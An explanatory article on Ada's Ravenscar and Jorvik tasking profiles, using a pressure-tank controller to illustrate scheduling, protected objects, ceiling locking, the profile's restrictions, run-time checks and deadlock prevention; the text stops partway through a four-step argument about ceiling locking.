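# The Ravenscar and Jorvik profiles: restricting Ada tasking so that concurrent programs can be analysed

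## What is the Ravenscar profile, and what problem does it solve?

The Ravenscar profile is a subset of Ada, a programming language used since 1983, mainly for large safety-critical and security-critical projects and for computers built into machines. Ada has built-in support for concurrency, so a program can contain several activities that run side by side. The profile forbids most of the concurrency features so that engineers can work out before the program runs whether every activity will always finish on time. A programmer enables it with `pragma Profile (Ravenscar);`. The compiler then rejects most uses of the forbidden features and leaves a few checks to run time. The profile is named after the Yorkshire village where a workshop drew up the first version in 1997. Ada 2022 added a less restrictive profile called Jorvik.

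### One program, several rhythms

A controller for a pressurised tank might read the pressure and set a valve, adjust a heater, write a log, and shut everything down when an operator presses the stop button. Scheduling theory describes each job with three numbers. The worst-case execution time, C, is an upper bound on the processor time one activation needs. The period, T, is the shortest time between successive releases of the job. The deadline, D, is the time after release by which the job must finish.

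| Job | C (ms) | T (ms) | D (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| React to the stop button | 1 | 100 | 5 |
| Read pressure, set valve | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Adjust heater | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Write log record | 12 | 40 | 40 |

The last three jobs are periodic, meaning that a clock releases them at a fixed rate. The stop button is sporadic, meaning that it can go off at any moment, but never twice within 100 ms. The 5 ms deadline is hard because missing it could wreck the tank, while the logging deadline is soft because a late record still has some value. The sum of C/T over the four jobs is 0.71, so the processor is busy at most 71 per cent of the time.

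The traditional way to run such a program is a cyclic executive, a single loop that calls procedures in an order the programmer fixes in advance. The programmer divides time into frames, here 10 ms long, and the loop repeats the same four frames every 40 ms. The pressure job runs in all four frames and the heater job runs in the first and third, which leaves 4, 8, 4 and 8 ms free respectively.

Logging takes 12 ms, and no frame has that much time to spare. The programmer therefore has to split the logging procedure into two 6 ms pieces, save the partial results, and run one piece in frame two and the other in frame four. The stop button is harder to handle, because the loop detects a press only when it checks the button. Reacting takes 1 ms of the 5 ms allowed, so the loop must check at least every 4 ms, which means putting a check for the stop button in the middle of the logging code.

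Builders of critical systems have accepted this awkwardness for good reasons. As Ruiz points out in *Ada 2005 for High-Integrity Systems*, each procedure runs to completion, so procedures can share data through ordinary variables without ever reading one that is half-changed. Checking the timing only requires adding up the execution times in each frame. Later changes are harder. If the log job grows to 18 ms, it needs more than two pieces, although the processor would be only about 86 per cent busy. If someone adds a sensor that must be read every 15 ms, the usual rule that the frame length divides every period shrinks the frames to 5 ms and expands the table from 4 entries to 24. The pressure and heater jobs then no longer fit in one frame together.

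Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega (2017) also argue, in general terms, in the University of York's *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* that a cyclic executive is easy to analyse but hard to design beyond moderate complexity, inflexible to change, and poorly suited to sporadic events and error recovery. *Ada and cyclic runtime scheduling*, a study of how Ada programs might use the technique, likewise contrasts the technique's easy timing with a very high maintenance penalty over the life of the software.

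### Tasks and protected objects

In Ada, the programmer can write each job as a task: a thread of control with its own priority. The pressure job becomes

```ada
task Pressure_Control with Priority => 15;

task body Pressure_Control is
   Next : Time := Clock;
begin
   loop
      delay until Next;
      Latest.Put (Read_Sensor);
      Set_Valve;
      Next := Next + Milliseconds (10);
   end loop;
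end Pressure_Control;
```

The programmer gives the stop task priority 20, the heater 10 and the logger 5. The run-time system, a library that comes with the compiler, decides which task runs. Under fixed-priority preemptive scheduling, the ready task with the highest priority always runs, interrupting any lower-priority task at once. The logger can be a single 12 ms procedure again because the pressure task interrupts it whenever it is due. A sensor with a 15 ms period can be added as another task without redrawing a table.

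The drawback is that a task can now lose the processor at any point. Suppose the logger is copying the latest reading, a pressure and the time it was measured. After it copies the pressure, the pressure task interrupts and stores a new pair. The logger then resumes, copies the time, and records an old pressure with a new time. This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which tasks happen to run, and some orders give wrong results. Such a bug may show up once in a million runs, so testing can easily miss it.

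Ada's defence is the protected object, which holds shared data that tasks can reach only through the object's own operations.

```ada
protected Latest with Priority => 15 is
   procedure Put (R : Reading);    -- store pressure and time together
   function Get return Reading;    -- fetch both together
private
   Current : Reading;
end Latest;
```

While the logger is inside `Get`, no other task can be inside `Put`, so the logger never sees half an update.

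Protected objects can also make a task wait for something to happen. An entry is an operation that a caller may have to wait for, and its barrier is the Boolean condition that must be true before the caller may proceed. The barrier here is the word `Pressed` after `when`:

```ada
protected Stop_Button is
   procedure Press with Attach_Handler => Button_Line;
   entry Wait;
private
   Pressed : Boolean := False;
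end Stop_Button;

protected body Stop_Button is
   procedure Press is
   begin
      Pressed := True;
   end Press;

   entry Wait when Pressed is
   begin
      Pressed := False;
   end Wait;
end Stop_Button;
```

The stop task calls `Stop_Button.Wait`. The barrier is false, so the run-time system suspends the task, which then uses no processor time. When the operator hits the button, the hardware interrupt runs `Press`. As `Press` finishes, the run-time system re-evaluates the barrier, which is now true, and completes the waiting call. The stop task is now ready, and it runs immediately because it has the highest priority. No other procedure has to check the button.

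Full Ada also has an older mechanism, the rendezvous, in which the entry belongs to a task. Whichever arrives first, the caller or the accepting task, waits for the other, and the caller is blocked until the accepting task has finished serving it. A task that offers several such services uses a select statement, which waits for one of several events or gives up after a time limit.

```ada
select
   accept Store (R : Reading) do
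      Current := R;
   end Store;
or
   accept Fetch (R : out Reading) do
      R := Current;
   end Fetch;
or
   delay 0.5;
   Report_Silence;
end select;
```

This task protects `Current` by being the only task that accesses it. If no other task calls it for half a second, it reports that no call has arrived. In Ada 83, the first version of the language, the rendezvous had to do everything, including protecting shared data. The Ada 95 Rationale's *Tasking* chapter explains that the rendezvous had relatively high overhead because it was so general, and that the 1995 revision added protected objects as a data-oriented mechanism with less overhead.

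### What can still go wrong

Protected objects remove the race in the logging example, but any scheme that makes tasks wait for one another introduces other hazards. The current edition of the ISO/IEC handbook, *Guidance for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* (2025), defines the main ones.

In a priority inversion, a high-priority task waits for something that a low-priority task is using. Suppose an ordinary lock guards the latest reading. The logger takes the lock, and then the pressure task wakes and has to wait for it. This would be harmless if the logger finished in a few microseconds. But now the heater task wakes. It doesn't use the lock, but its priority is higher than the logger's, so it runs for 4 ms while the logger still holds the lock. The pressure task therefore has to wait for the heater, even though its own priority is higher. With ten middle-priority tasks it could wait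 for all ten, several times over, so the inversion has no bound. Ada's remedy is ceiling locking, under which a task inside a protected object runs at that object's ceiling priority, which is at least as high as the priority of any task that calls the object. In the code above, `Latest` has a ceiling of 15, so the heater cannot interrupt the logger while the logger is inside it. The pressure task may still be delayed, but only for the short time that the logger spends inside the object. The longest such delay is called the blocking time.

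A deadlock occurs when a group of tasks block each other permanently. For example, the logger might hold the reading and wait for the disk buffer while another task holds the disk buffer and waits for the reading.

Either of these can cause a missed deadline, as can overload or a job that runs longer than its C. A set of tasks is schedulable when every task in it always meets its deadline. In the cyclic executive, an engineer could check the table frame by frame. With preemptive tasks, there are too many possible interleavings for testing to cover, so the assurance has to come from a worst-case calculation.

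### Why full Ada tasking resists analysis

Burns and colleagues write that analysing a program with unrestricted use of the rendezvous, select statements and abort "is not currently feasible", and ISO/IEC kept the sentence in 2025. This is a claim about practice, not a theorem. An engineer could probably bound the waiting time in the small select statement above by hand, given enough knowledge of its callers, but there is no method that gives a trustworthy answer for an arbitrary Ada program.

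One problem is that the set of tasks can change while a full Ada program runs. The program can create tasks dynamically, and if a procedure declares tasks, every call creates new ones. Priorities can change too. A timing calculation for the logger has to add up all the processor time that higher-priority tasks might take from it, which is impossible if those tasks can't be listed in advance.

Waiting times are also hard to predict. The caller in a rendezvous waits until the accepting task reaches the right `accept`, and how long that takes depends on what that task was doing before, which may include another rendezvous. Several callers can queue on one entry, and the last waits for everyone ahead. When two entries of a protected object open at the same moment, the order of service is not determined. Ada also allows one task to abort another, and one form of select statement cancels code partway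 through when some event occurs, so an analyst has to consider the consequences of stopping at almost any point.

The third obstacle is the run-time system, which matters even to a programmer who uses none of the exotic features. In fields such as aviation, the developer must give the certifying authority evidence that all the code on board is safe, including library code. The run-time system for full Ada concurrency has to track queues of waiting tasks, parent and child tasks, aborts in progress and much else. Burns and colleagues observe that its data structures can be in a very large number of states, which makes it very hard for a compiler vendor to produce evidence at the highest integrity levels.

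For years, the subsets of Ada 83 for high-integrity work left out tasking entirely, on the grounds that it was non-deterministic and inefficient. Their users went back to the cyclic executive, although Ada had been designed to support a better approach.

### From a Yorkshire hotel to an ISO document

Two developments made a middle course possible. Scheduling theorists had found ways to calculate worst-case behaviour under fixed priorities, provided that tasks interact only in limited ways. The 1995 revision of Ada had also added protected objects, ceiling locking and an annex for real-time systems. The Ravenscar profile keeps the parts of Ada's tasking that let programs fit the theory. Ruiz summarises the underlying model as a single processor, a fixed number of tasks, a single event that releases each task, and no interaction except through protected data.

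The Eighth International Real-Time Ada Workshop met in April 1997. Thornley (1998), in *Space Station S/W in Ada*, recalled that it was held at the Ravenscar Hotel in North Yorkshire. The workshop's papers included Burns and Wellings (1997), *Restricted Tasking Models*. According to Burns and colleagues, by the end of the meeting the participants had a profile almost identical to the one in force twenty years later. Thornley, writing in an online discussion of why the space station's Ada software might be avoiding tasks, also reported that at least one vendor planned a certifiable run-time system for the new subset.

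The ninth workshop, in March 1999, reaffirmed the definition and added the suspension object, a simple flag on which one task waits until another sets it. It is lighter than a protected object when the tasks don't need to exchange data. Burns (1999) set out the whole definition in *The Ravenscar Profile*, a four-page article in the journal *Ada Letters* that implementers worked from for the next few years. After a tenth workshop in September 2000, Burns's revised *The Ravenscar Profile* counted at least two full implementations but acknowledged that the profile was still only a de facto standard. To change that, the workshop's participants sent the profile to the group that maintains the Ada language.

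The eleventh workshop settled the formal wording in April 2002. Brosgol reports in *Future of the Ada Language and Language Changes* that participants voted fifteen to none to drop the original profile's requirement that tasks never terminate. They objected that a compiler cannot enforce this rule and that it seemed not to help implementers. The rule was later restored, and the definition in Ada Resource Association's *The Ravenscar Profile*, part of the annotated manual for Ada 2005, lists `No_Task_Termination` among the restrictions. Burns and colleagues date the profile's formal status from 2002, but this manual marks it as new relative to Ada 95, so Ada 2005 is the first version of the language standard to contain it. Ruiz notes that compiler vendors had to implement it from then on.

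The editors considered a more descriptive name and kept "Ravenscar" because everyone already used it. *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles*, the corresponding part of the 2022 manual, explains that "Jorvik" is the Viking name for the nearby city of York.

Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega published the handbook as a York technical report in January 2003. ISO/IEC adopted it unchanged in 2005 as TR 24718, *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile*. The York team revised their text in June 2017 to follow Ada 2012, but ISO/IEC did not update its version until January 2025, when it published TS 24718.

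ISO/IEC list two main changes since 2005. The first is cosmetic: programmers now set a task's priority with the `with Priority =>` form used above instead of a separate directive. The second affects the analysis. The 2005 text covered a profile for one processor, whereas the 2025 edition covers several cores and requires a fixed assignment of tasks to them. It also names more language features that the profile excludes to keep the run-time system simple. Some of the wording is softer too. The York text said that critical real-time software "must be provably predictable", while the 2025 edition says that it "can be demonstrated as predictable", though this may reflect a change of editors more than a loss of confidence. None of the 2025 edition's clause headings mentions Jorvik.

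### The bargain

A programmer who adopts Ravenscar gives up creating tasks at run time, the rendezvous, the select statement with its time limits, and the ability to abort a task. In return, the program has a fixed list of tasks, each normally waiting for one kind of event, and a run-time system small enough to certify. Engineers can then calculate whether all deadlines hold in every possible run. Burns and Dobbing, in *The Ravenscar Profile for Real-Time and High Integrity Systems*, call this the first direct support for deterministic concurrent software in an international standard language, though as two of the profile's chief promoters they have an interest in saying so. The deadline calculation is worthless if its inputs are wrong, for example if the logger sometimes needs 15 ms and the engineer wrote down 12. Scheduling analysis also cannot show whether 5 ms was soon enough to save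 the tank.

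## What does Ravenscar allow and forbid, and what is each rule for?

Clause D.13 of the Ada 2022 standard, *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles*, defines `pragma Profile (Ravenscar);` as equivalent to three policies and 26 restrictions. The policies determine how the run-time system schedules tasks and protects shared data. Each restriction forbids one Ada feature or sets a numerical limit on it.

Other lists of the restrictions are often older. The manual for GCC, which includes an Ada compiler, omits two of the 26, `No_Dynamic_CPU_Assignment` and the ban on the package `Ada.Synchronous_Barriers`. It also implies that no task can wait at an entry, when in fact one can.

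### What remains

Burns and colleagues start with the features Ravenscar allows. A Ravenscar program consists of tasks and protected objects at library level, meaning in the program's outermost packages, so they all exist for as long as the program runs. Each task has a fixed priority and stays on one processor. A protected object can have any number of procedures and functions but at most one entry, and at most one task can wait at that entry. The entry's barrier must be a constant or a single Boolean stored inside the object, such as `Pressed` in the stop button.

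A task can wait until a set time with `delay until`, or wait at a protected entry or on a suspension object. Ravenscar also allows interrupt handlers, provided the program text attaches each one to its interrupt, as `Attach_Handler` did for `Press`. Tasks can share simple variables marked `Atomic`, which the processor reads and writes indivisibly.

Burns and colleagues recommend a few standard templates, which they think cover a large class of applications. The most common is the cyclic task, which the clock releases at a fixed rate. The version below is a task type, so one body can serve several sensors on the tank:

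```ada
task type Sampler (Level    : System.Priority;
                   Every_Ms : Positive;
                   Channel  : Positive)
   with Priority => Level;

task body Sampler is
   Step : constant Time_Span := Milliseconds (Every_Ms);
   Next : Time := Clock;               -- first release: at once
begin
   loop                                -- no exit: the task never ends
      delay until Next;                -- the only place where it waits
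      Store (Channel, Read_Sensor (Channel));
      Next := Next + Step;             -- one period after the last release
   end loop;
end Sampler;

Inlet  : Sampler (Level => 15, Every_Ms => 10, Channel => 1);
Outlet : Sampler (Level => 12, Every_Ms => 20, Channel => 2);
```

The compiler can still count the tasks exactly from the two declarations at the end. `Next` advances by one whole period on each loop, so if a higher-priority task makes `Inlet` start 1 ms late, its next release is still on the 10 ms grid and the lateness doesn't accumulate. Each task here reads the clock separately at start-up, so their first releases differ slightly. Where the order between tasks matters, Burns and colleagues have every task fetch a common start time from a small protected object.

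The other main template is the event-triggered task, which waits for a signal from an interrupt or from another task. For the stop button it looks like this:

```ada
task Stop_Handler with Priority => 20;

task body Stop_Handler is
   Earliest : Time;
begin
   loop
      Stop_Button.Wait;                        -- waits for the interrupt
      Earliest := Clock + Milliseconds (100);
      Shut_Down;
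      delay until Earliest;                    -- keeps releases 100 ms apart
   end loop;
end Stop_Handler;
```

The timing figures for the tank assume that the stop button sends a signal at most once every 100 ms. A worn switch may bounce and send several within a few milliseconds. Even then, the final `delay until` limits the task to one response every 100 ms. A press during the pause sets `Pressed` again, so the task deals with it when the pause ends. Several presses during one pause count as one. The handler `Press` still runs on every bounce, so the engineer has to account for its execution time separately.

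If the signal carries no data, a suspension object is enough. The waiting task calls `Suspend_Until_True (Log_Due)` at the top of its loop and another task calls `Set_True (Log_Due)`. A protected entry is better when the signal must carry data, because the signalling procedure can store the data and open the barrier in one operation that no other task can interleave with.

The profile does not enforce either template. None of its 26 restrictions stops a task from waiting in three different places in its loop. But timing analysis requires each task to have a single releasing event, so a team that wants the analysis has to adopt the templates as its own coding rule.

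### A fixed list of tasks

The grouping below largely follows Burns and colleagues' rationale. Ten of the restrictions keep constant everything that competes for processor time.

| Restriction | What it rules out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `No_Task_Hierarchy` | Declaring a task inside a procedure or another task | Such tasks come and go with the code around them |
| `No_Task_Allocators` | Creating a task with `new` | The number of tasks could grow during a run |
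| `No_Task_Termination` | A task reaching its end | A job could vanish without anyone noticing |
| `No_Abort_Statements` | One task killing another | Abort makes behaviour hard to predict and the run-time system large |
| `No_Specific_Termination_Handlers` | A separate handler for the end of each task | Leaves one handler for the whole program |
| `No_Dynamic_Priorities` | Changing a task's priority or an object's ceiling during the run | The calculation treats both as constants |
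| `No_Dynamic_Attachment` | Connecting or disconnecting interrupt handlers during the run | Handlers use processor time, so the list of them must be complete |
| `No_Local_Timing_Events` | Declaring a timing event (a procedure that the clock calls at a set time) inside a procedure or task | Timing events use processor time as well |
| `No_Dynamic_CPU_Assignment` | Choosing a task's processor during the run | Each processor needs its own fixed list of tasks |
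| No use of `System.Multiprocessors.Dispatching_Domains` | Setting up groups of processors that share tasks | Such programs are too hard to analyse at present |

In a 40 ms stretch, the tank's logger can lose 8 ms to the pressure task, 8 ms to the heater and 1 ms to the stop task. That 17 ms total is an upper bound only if nothing else can run ahead of the logger, so the list of tasks must be complete.

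Ravenscar forbids tasks from ending because a program cannot create replacements. If a heater task ends, the freed processor time can only help the other tasks meet their deadlines, but the heater task is gone until someone restarts the system. A task with nothing left to do should wait indefinitely for its event, which uses no processor time.

As a side effect of the two multiprocessor rules, every task runs on the same processor, even if the chip has several, unless the programmer explicitly assigns tasks to processors.

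### Fixed routes between tasks

The next four restrictions keep the connections between tasks constant as well.

| Restriction | What it rules out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `Max_Task_Entries => 0` | Entries that belong to tasks, and with them the rendezvous | The caller's wait would depend on what the accepting task was doing |
| `No_Select_Statements` | Every form of select, including time limits | The program could not fix in advance which event a task responds to |
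| `No_Local_Protected_Objects` | Declaring a protected object inside a procedure, a task or another protected object | An object that only one task can reach is useless for sharing |
| `No_Protected_Type_Allocators` | Creating a protected object with `new` | Blocking times require a complete list of protected objects |

Under these rules, tasks can synchronise only through protected objects and suspension objects, and an engineer can bound the execution time of the mechanism that resumes a waiting task. A team can then draw the whole program as a diagram of tasks, protected objects and the calls between them, and the diagram stays correct for the entire run.

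### Predictable waiting

Eight restrictions concern the moment at which a waiting task becomes ready again.

| Restriction | What it rules out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `Max_Protected_Entries => 1` | A second entry on a protected object | Two barriers could open together, with no fixed order of service |
| `Max_Entry_Queue_Length => 1` | A second task waiting at the same entry | The wait would depend on the length of the queue |
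| `Simple_Barriers` | Barriers that compute something | The run-time system needs a constant time to test a barrier |
| `No_Requeue_Statements` | Passing a waiting caller on to another entry | The release would depend on a second condition, chosen during the run |
| No use of `Ada.Synchronous_Barriers` | Objects that hold a group of tasks until the last one arrives | Each waiting point should release one task |
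| No use of `Ada.Asynchronous_Task_Control` | One task freezing and unfreezing another | A task could stop at any point in its code |
| `No_Relative_Delay` | Waiting for a length of time, as in `delay 0.02` | An interruption can make the wait end late |
| No use of `Ada.Calendar` | Timing by the calendar clock | The clock is coarse, and may jump |

A barrier delays even tasks that never wait at it. Each time a task finishes a procedure of a protected object, the run-time system tests the barrier again before that task can continue. In full Ada the barrier can be any Boolean expression, so it can call a function that takes a long time or one that raises an exception, Ada's signal that something has gone wrong.

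Suppose the logger should wake once ten records have accumulated. Full Ada allows `entry Take when Count >= 10`. A Ravenscar compiler rejects it, so the programmer adds a Boolean called `Full` to the protected object and updates it in every procedure that changes `Count`. The comparison still takes time, but it is now part of an ordinary procedure and can be counted in that procedure's execution time. Testing the barrier takes only a single read from memory.

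Ravenscar allows each protected object at most one entry and each entry at most one waiting caller, so after any protected procedure the run-time system has at most one barrier to test and one waiting call to complete.

Ada 2022 relaxed the barrier rule slightly. Older descriptions, such as the 2017 York guide, require a plain Boolean variable. According to the Annotated Ada Reference Manual's *Tasking Restrictions*, a barrier can now also be a Boolean inside a record or array that belongs to the protected object, such as `State.Ready`, because common patterns for static analysis use such names.

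Ravenscar forbids relative delays because a task can be preempted between calculating a delay and starting it. Suppose the heater task's next release is due at 100 ms. The task reads the clock at 97 ms and requests a delay of 3 ms, but the pressure task preempts it for 2 ms before the delay begins. The 3 ms then count from 99 ms, and the heater task wakes at 102 ms. `delay until` avoids this because the programmer specifies an absolute time, which preemption does not change.

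`Ada.Calendar` supplies the time of day and has to cover a range of about 200 years, so its clock is usually much coarser than the one in `Ada.Real_Time`. Only the `Ada.Real_Time` clock has to run steadily forwards. If somebody set the calendar clock back an hour, a heater that relied on it might wait an hour for its next release.

Ada 2012 as first published allowed the synchronous barriers package under Ravenscar, but a later correction banned it. *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles* explains that the package broke a fundamental requirement of the profile, that each waiting point can block and release only one task. It also calls it doubtful that any Ravenscar run-time system had ever usefully supported the package.

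### Memory and the run-time system

The remaining four restrictions keep the run-time system small and its use of memory constant. `No_Implicit_Heap_Allocations` stops the compiler and the run-time system from taking memory from the heap, the shared pool for data created as a program runs, unless the programmer asks for it with `new`. The ban on `Ada.Task_Attributes`, a package for attaching extra data to each task, serves the same purpose. A vendor could reserve space for this data in advance, but Burns and colleagues thought the feature didn't suit a static program.

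The programmer can still use `new` for ordinary data. Burns and colleagues advise against it if the application cannot control how the pool manages its storage.

The other two restrictions exclude `Ada.Execution_Time.Timers` and `Ada.Execution_Time.Group_Budgets`. With a timer, a program can run a handler as soon as a task has used more than a given amount of processor time. A group budget applies such a limit to several tasks together. Burns and colleagues defend leaving them out on the grounds that it simplifies the run-time system, but admit that it makes recovery from timing errors harder.

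The ban on execution-time timers seems the most questionable of the 26 choices. The deadline calculation depends on worst-case execution times, and a timer would detect when the logger exceeded the 12 ms that the engineer had assumed. A Ravenscar program can still measure each task's execution time, but the programmer has to write code to check it.

The Annotated Ada Reference Manual leaves it to each implementation whether restrictions make a program smaller or faster, but advises vendors to take advantage of them. GCC, for example, automatically selects a simplified and more efficient version of its tasking library when the Ravenscar profile is on.

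### The three policies

Restrictions remove features. The policies fix how the surviving features behave, which matters because Ada otherwise leaves much of this to the compiler vendor.

`FIFO_Within_Priorities` is fixed-priority preemptive scheduling, the scheme in the tank example, plus rules for tasks of equal priority. Under the Ada Reference Manual's *Preemptive Dispatching*, the run-time system keeps a queue of ready tasks for each priority. A task that becomes ready joins the back of its queue, and a task that loses the processor to a higher-priority one goes to the front. Suppose a new pump task shares priority 10 with the heater and becomes ready while the heater is running. The pump task waits, and if the pressure task then interrupts the heater and finishes, the heater resumes first because it is at the front of the queue. Tasks of equal priority therefore don't take turns partway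 through their work. Vendors must also document the longest time the run-time system's own work can delay a task, and the timing calculation should include that delay.

`Ceiling_Locking` makes a task inside a protected object run at that object's ceiling priority. On a single processor, this prevents the deadlocks that ordinary locks can cause. The Ada Rapporteur Group's *Priority Ceiling Locking* specifies that an object gets the highest ordinary priority if the programmer gives no ceiling. That is safe for every ordinary task but can cause needless delays. For example, the logger could hold up the stop task while copying a reading that the stop task never uses.

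`Stop_Button` contains an interrupt handler, so its default ceiling is in the range reserved for interrupts. Some interrupts have to wait while a task is inside such an object, which is a good reason to keep its operations very short.

`Detect_Blocking` requires an exception when a task waits during a protected action, which is the time it spends executing inside a protected object. A task must not wait there, and doing so would undermine the other two policies. In full Ada, this waiting is a bounded error, meaning a mistake for which the standard lists the possible consequences. The Annotated Ada Reference Manual gives them as an exception, a deadlock, or a second task starting work inside the same object, which defeats the object's purpose.

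The last of those consequences follows from how a single-processor system implements ceiling locking. Burns and colleagues point out that such a system needs no actual lock, because the ceiling priority alone keeps other callers from running. That works only while the task inside the object keeps the processor. If that task paused to wait for something, another caller could run and enter the object.

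### What the compiler rejects

The Ada Reference Manual's *Pragma Restrictions and Pragma Profile* distinguishes requirements on the program's text from requirements on its run-time behaviour. Of the 26 Ravenscar restrictions, 24 concern the text. A build tool can check them without running the program, and the check covers every unit, including third-party libraries. One `select` statement in a purchased communications package stops the build, unless the compiler can tell that the statement is unreachable and generates no code for it.

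This is the simplest part of working with Ravenscar for a programmer. *Use the Ravenscar Profile*, a coding guideline from AdaCore, the company behind the Ada compiler GNAT, shows a task that breaks the profile by waiting with `delay 1.0;` before printing each message. The build fails, and the corrected version uses `delay until`, as `Sampler` does.

Two of the 24 also need a check at run time, because Ada lets a program allocate an object whose exact type is unknown until then. When a program does this, the run-time system checks that the new object contains no task or protected object, and raises the exception `Program_Error` if it does.

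### What shows up only at run time

Whether a program obeys the queue limit, the ban on termination, and the ceiling and blocking rules depends on what happens during a run. AdaCore's *Standard and Implementation Defined Restrictions* confirms that GNAT checks the queue limit at run time. A compiler may reject a program earlier if every possible run would break one of these rules, but few mistakes are that obvious. Each of the three faults below raises `Program_Error`, and careful testing could miss any of them.

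The first is a task calling an entry where another task is already waiting. Suppose a maintainer adds a task that lights a warning lamp and has it call `Stop_Button.Wait` too. Which task gets the exception depends on timing. If the stop task is already waiting, the lamp task gets it. But the stop task spends 100 ms after each press in its final `delay until`. If the lamp task calls during that pause, it takes the single waiting place, and the stop task gets the exception when it returns to the entry. A second task waiting on a suspension object gets the same exception.

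A ceiling violation can stay hidden for longer. The protected object `Latest` has a ceiling of 15, the priority of the pressure task. Suppose someone changes `Shut_Down` so that it first records the current pressure by calling `Latest.Get`. The stop task has priority 20, which is above the ceiling, so the call raises `Program_Error` the first time someone presses the button. Tests in which nobody presses the button would not reveal the error. Raising the ceiling to 20 fixes it, but the logger can then delay the stop task for as long as the logger spends inside `Latest`.

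The third fault is waiting inside a protected action. The other restrictions remove many ways of doing this, such as task entry calls and relative delays. The main ones left are `delay until`, a call to a protected entry, and `Suspend_Until_True`. Under the Ada Reference Manual's *Pragma Detect_Blocking*, the compiler may reject a program that has one of these directly in the body of a protected procedure. If it is in another procedure that the protected procedure calls, an exception may be raised only at run time.

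Ada 2022 offers a stronger check, which the profile does not require. According to the Annotated Ada Reference Manual's *Intertask Communication*, a programmer can mark a protected object as `Nonblocking`, and the compiler then looks for forbidden operations in everything the object calls.

`Detect_Blocking` does not catch every blocking operation, according to the Ada Reference Manual. If a protected procedure calls a disk driver written in C and the driver waits for the disk, the run-time system will probably not detect it. This matters in practice because real systems contain a good deal of C.

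### When a task tries to end

Since no task can abort another, a Ravenscar task can end only by reaching the end of its body or through an exception it doesn't handle. An infinite loop as the last statement keeps it from reaching the end, but any of the three run-time faults can still cause an unhandled exception. For example, if the stop task calls `Latest.Get` in violation of the ceiling and has no exception handler, the exception ends the task, and nothing shuts the tank down.

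The standard makes the outcome implementation-defined, so compiler vendors choose it and must document it. Burns and colleagues list some possibilities: the task disappears silently, it stays for ever in a state just short of termination, or the program's termination handler runs. In the silent case, the pressure, heater and logging tasks would carry on normally and nobody would know that the stop button no longer worked. The standard advises vendors that, if the programmer has installed a fall-back handler for the whole program, it should run when the first task tries to terminate. A careful team would install one that puts the tank into a safe state.

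AdaCore uses a stronger term for GNAT, calling tasks that terminate "erroneous", which in Ada describes execution whose effects the language does not define. Workshop participants objected in 2002 that a compiler cannot enforce this rule, and that is still true. The current rule requires the vendor to document what happens when a task terminates and leaves it to the programmer to prevent termination.

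An exception that stops a task is little help in a system that must keep running. If the program also follows some further coding rules, analysis tools can show before it runs that none of these errors will occur.

### What the profile leaves alone

The compiler will accept a Ravenscar program that contains a race condition. Under the profile, tasks are meant to share data only through protected objects, suspension objects and atomic variables, but Burns and colleagues state that the definition does not require a compiler to detect sharing by other means. If the logger and the pressure task share the latest reading through an ordinary variable, the program builds and runs, but it occasionally logs an old pressure with a new time.

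The profile also leaves a gap at start-up. Ada normally starts library-level tasks while the program is still initialising its packages, so a task can read a variable before it has been given a value. An interrupt handler can do the same. A separate directive, `pragma Partition_Elaboration_Policy (Sequential);`, prevents this by holding back every task and handler until initialisation has finished. Burns and colleagues recommend using it with the profile.

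The profile also places few restrictions on sequential code, the ordinary statements inside each task. The code in a Ravenscar task may recurse to any depth, allocate data with `new`, or contain a loop with no upper limit. Any of these can make the worst-case execution time impossible to bound, so projects that need the timing guarantee add further restrictions. Ada has several ready-made ones, such as `No_Recursion` and `No_Allocators`.

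`No_Exceptions` bans explicit `raise` statements and exception handlers, and it removes the checks that the compiler normally inserts, such as the check that an array index is within range. The errors those checks would have caught can still occur, and the program's behaviour is then undefined. Burns and colleagues advise projects to adopt the restriction only after static analysis has proved that no check could fail.

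## How does Ravenscar prevent deadlock, and which deadlocks can still happen?

On a single processor, Ravenscar prevents deadlocks in which each task is waiting to enter a protected object that another is using. It does not stop tasks from waiting for signals that never arrive, so a program can obey all 26 restrictions and still contain tasks that wait for each other for ever, although some descriptions of the profile suggest otherwise.

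### Two failures with ordinary locks

Suppose ordinary locks guard two things in the tank program, the latest reading and a buffer of records waiting to be written to disk. The logger locks the reading and then the buffer, while the pressure task locks them in the opposite order. The middle column below shows how the two tasks deadlock. The right-hand column shows the same run with protected objects and ceiling locking. Both objects have a ceiling of 15 because the pressure task, which has priority 15, calls both.

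| Time (ms) | Ordinary locks | Ceiling locking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Logger locks the reading | Logger enters the reading object, and its priority rises from 5 to 15 |
| 0.1 | Pressure task becomes ready, interrupts the logger and locks the buffer | Pressure task becomes ready, but 15 does not beat 15, so the logger keeps running |
| 0.2 | Pressure task tries to lock the reading and has to wait | Logger enters the buffer object as well |
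| 0.3 | Logger tries to lock the buffer and has to wait | Logger leaves both objects and drops to priority 5; the pressure task starts, and both objects are free |

With ordinary locks, each task ends up holding the lock the other needs. The stop and heater tasks carry on, so the program may seem to work, but nothing sets the valve any more. Programmers usually avoid this by making every task take the locks in the same order, but this rule is easy to break in a large program. With ceiling locking, the order does not matter.

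The next run shows a priority inversion. The logger needs the reading for 1 ms, the pressure task needs it as soon as it starts, and the heater doesn't need it at all.

| Time (ms) | Ordinary lock | Ceiling locking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Logger takes the lock | Logger enters the object at priority 15 |
| 0.5 | Pressure task starts, has to wait for the lock, and the logger resumes | Pressure task becomes ready but cannot interrupt |
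| 0.7 | Heater interrupts the logger | Heater becomes ready but cannot interrupt |
| 1.0 | Heater is running | Logger leaves the object; pressure task starts |
| 3.0 | Heater is running | Pressure task finishes; heater starts |
| 4.7 | Heater finishes; logger resumes | Heater is running |
| 5.0 | Logger releases the lock; pressure task continues | Heater is running |
| 7.0 | Pressure task finishes | Heater finishes |

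The pressure task needs 2 ms of processor time. With the ordinary lock it finishes 6.5 ms after its release, and one more middle-priority task like the heater would delay that to 10.5 ms, past the 10 ms deadline. With ceiling locking it finishes after 2.5 ms, however many middle-priority tasks there are.

### Why no task ever calls an occupied object

The argument for one processor takes four steps. Suppose the logger is inside `Latest`, whose ceiling is 15.

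1. The logger runs at priority 15 until it leaves.
2. It may not wait for anything while it is inside, so it is always ready to run.
3. Another task can therefore run only if its priority is above 15. A task at exactly 15 stays behind the logger in the queue for that priority.
4. A task with a priority above 15 may not call `Latest`.

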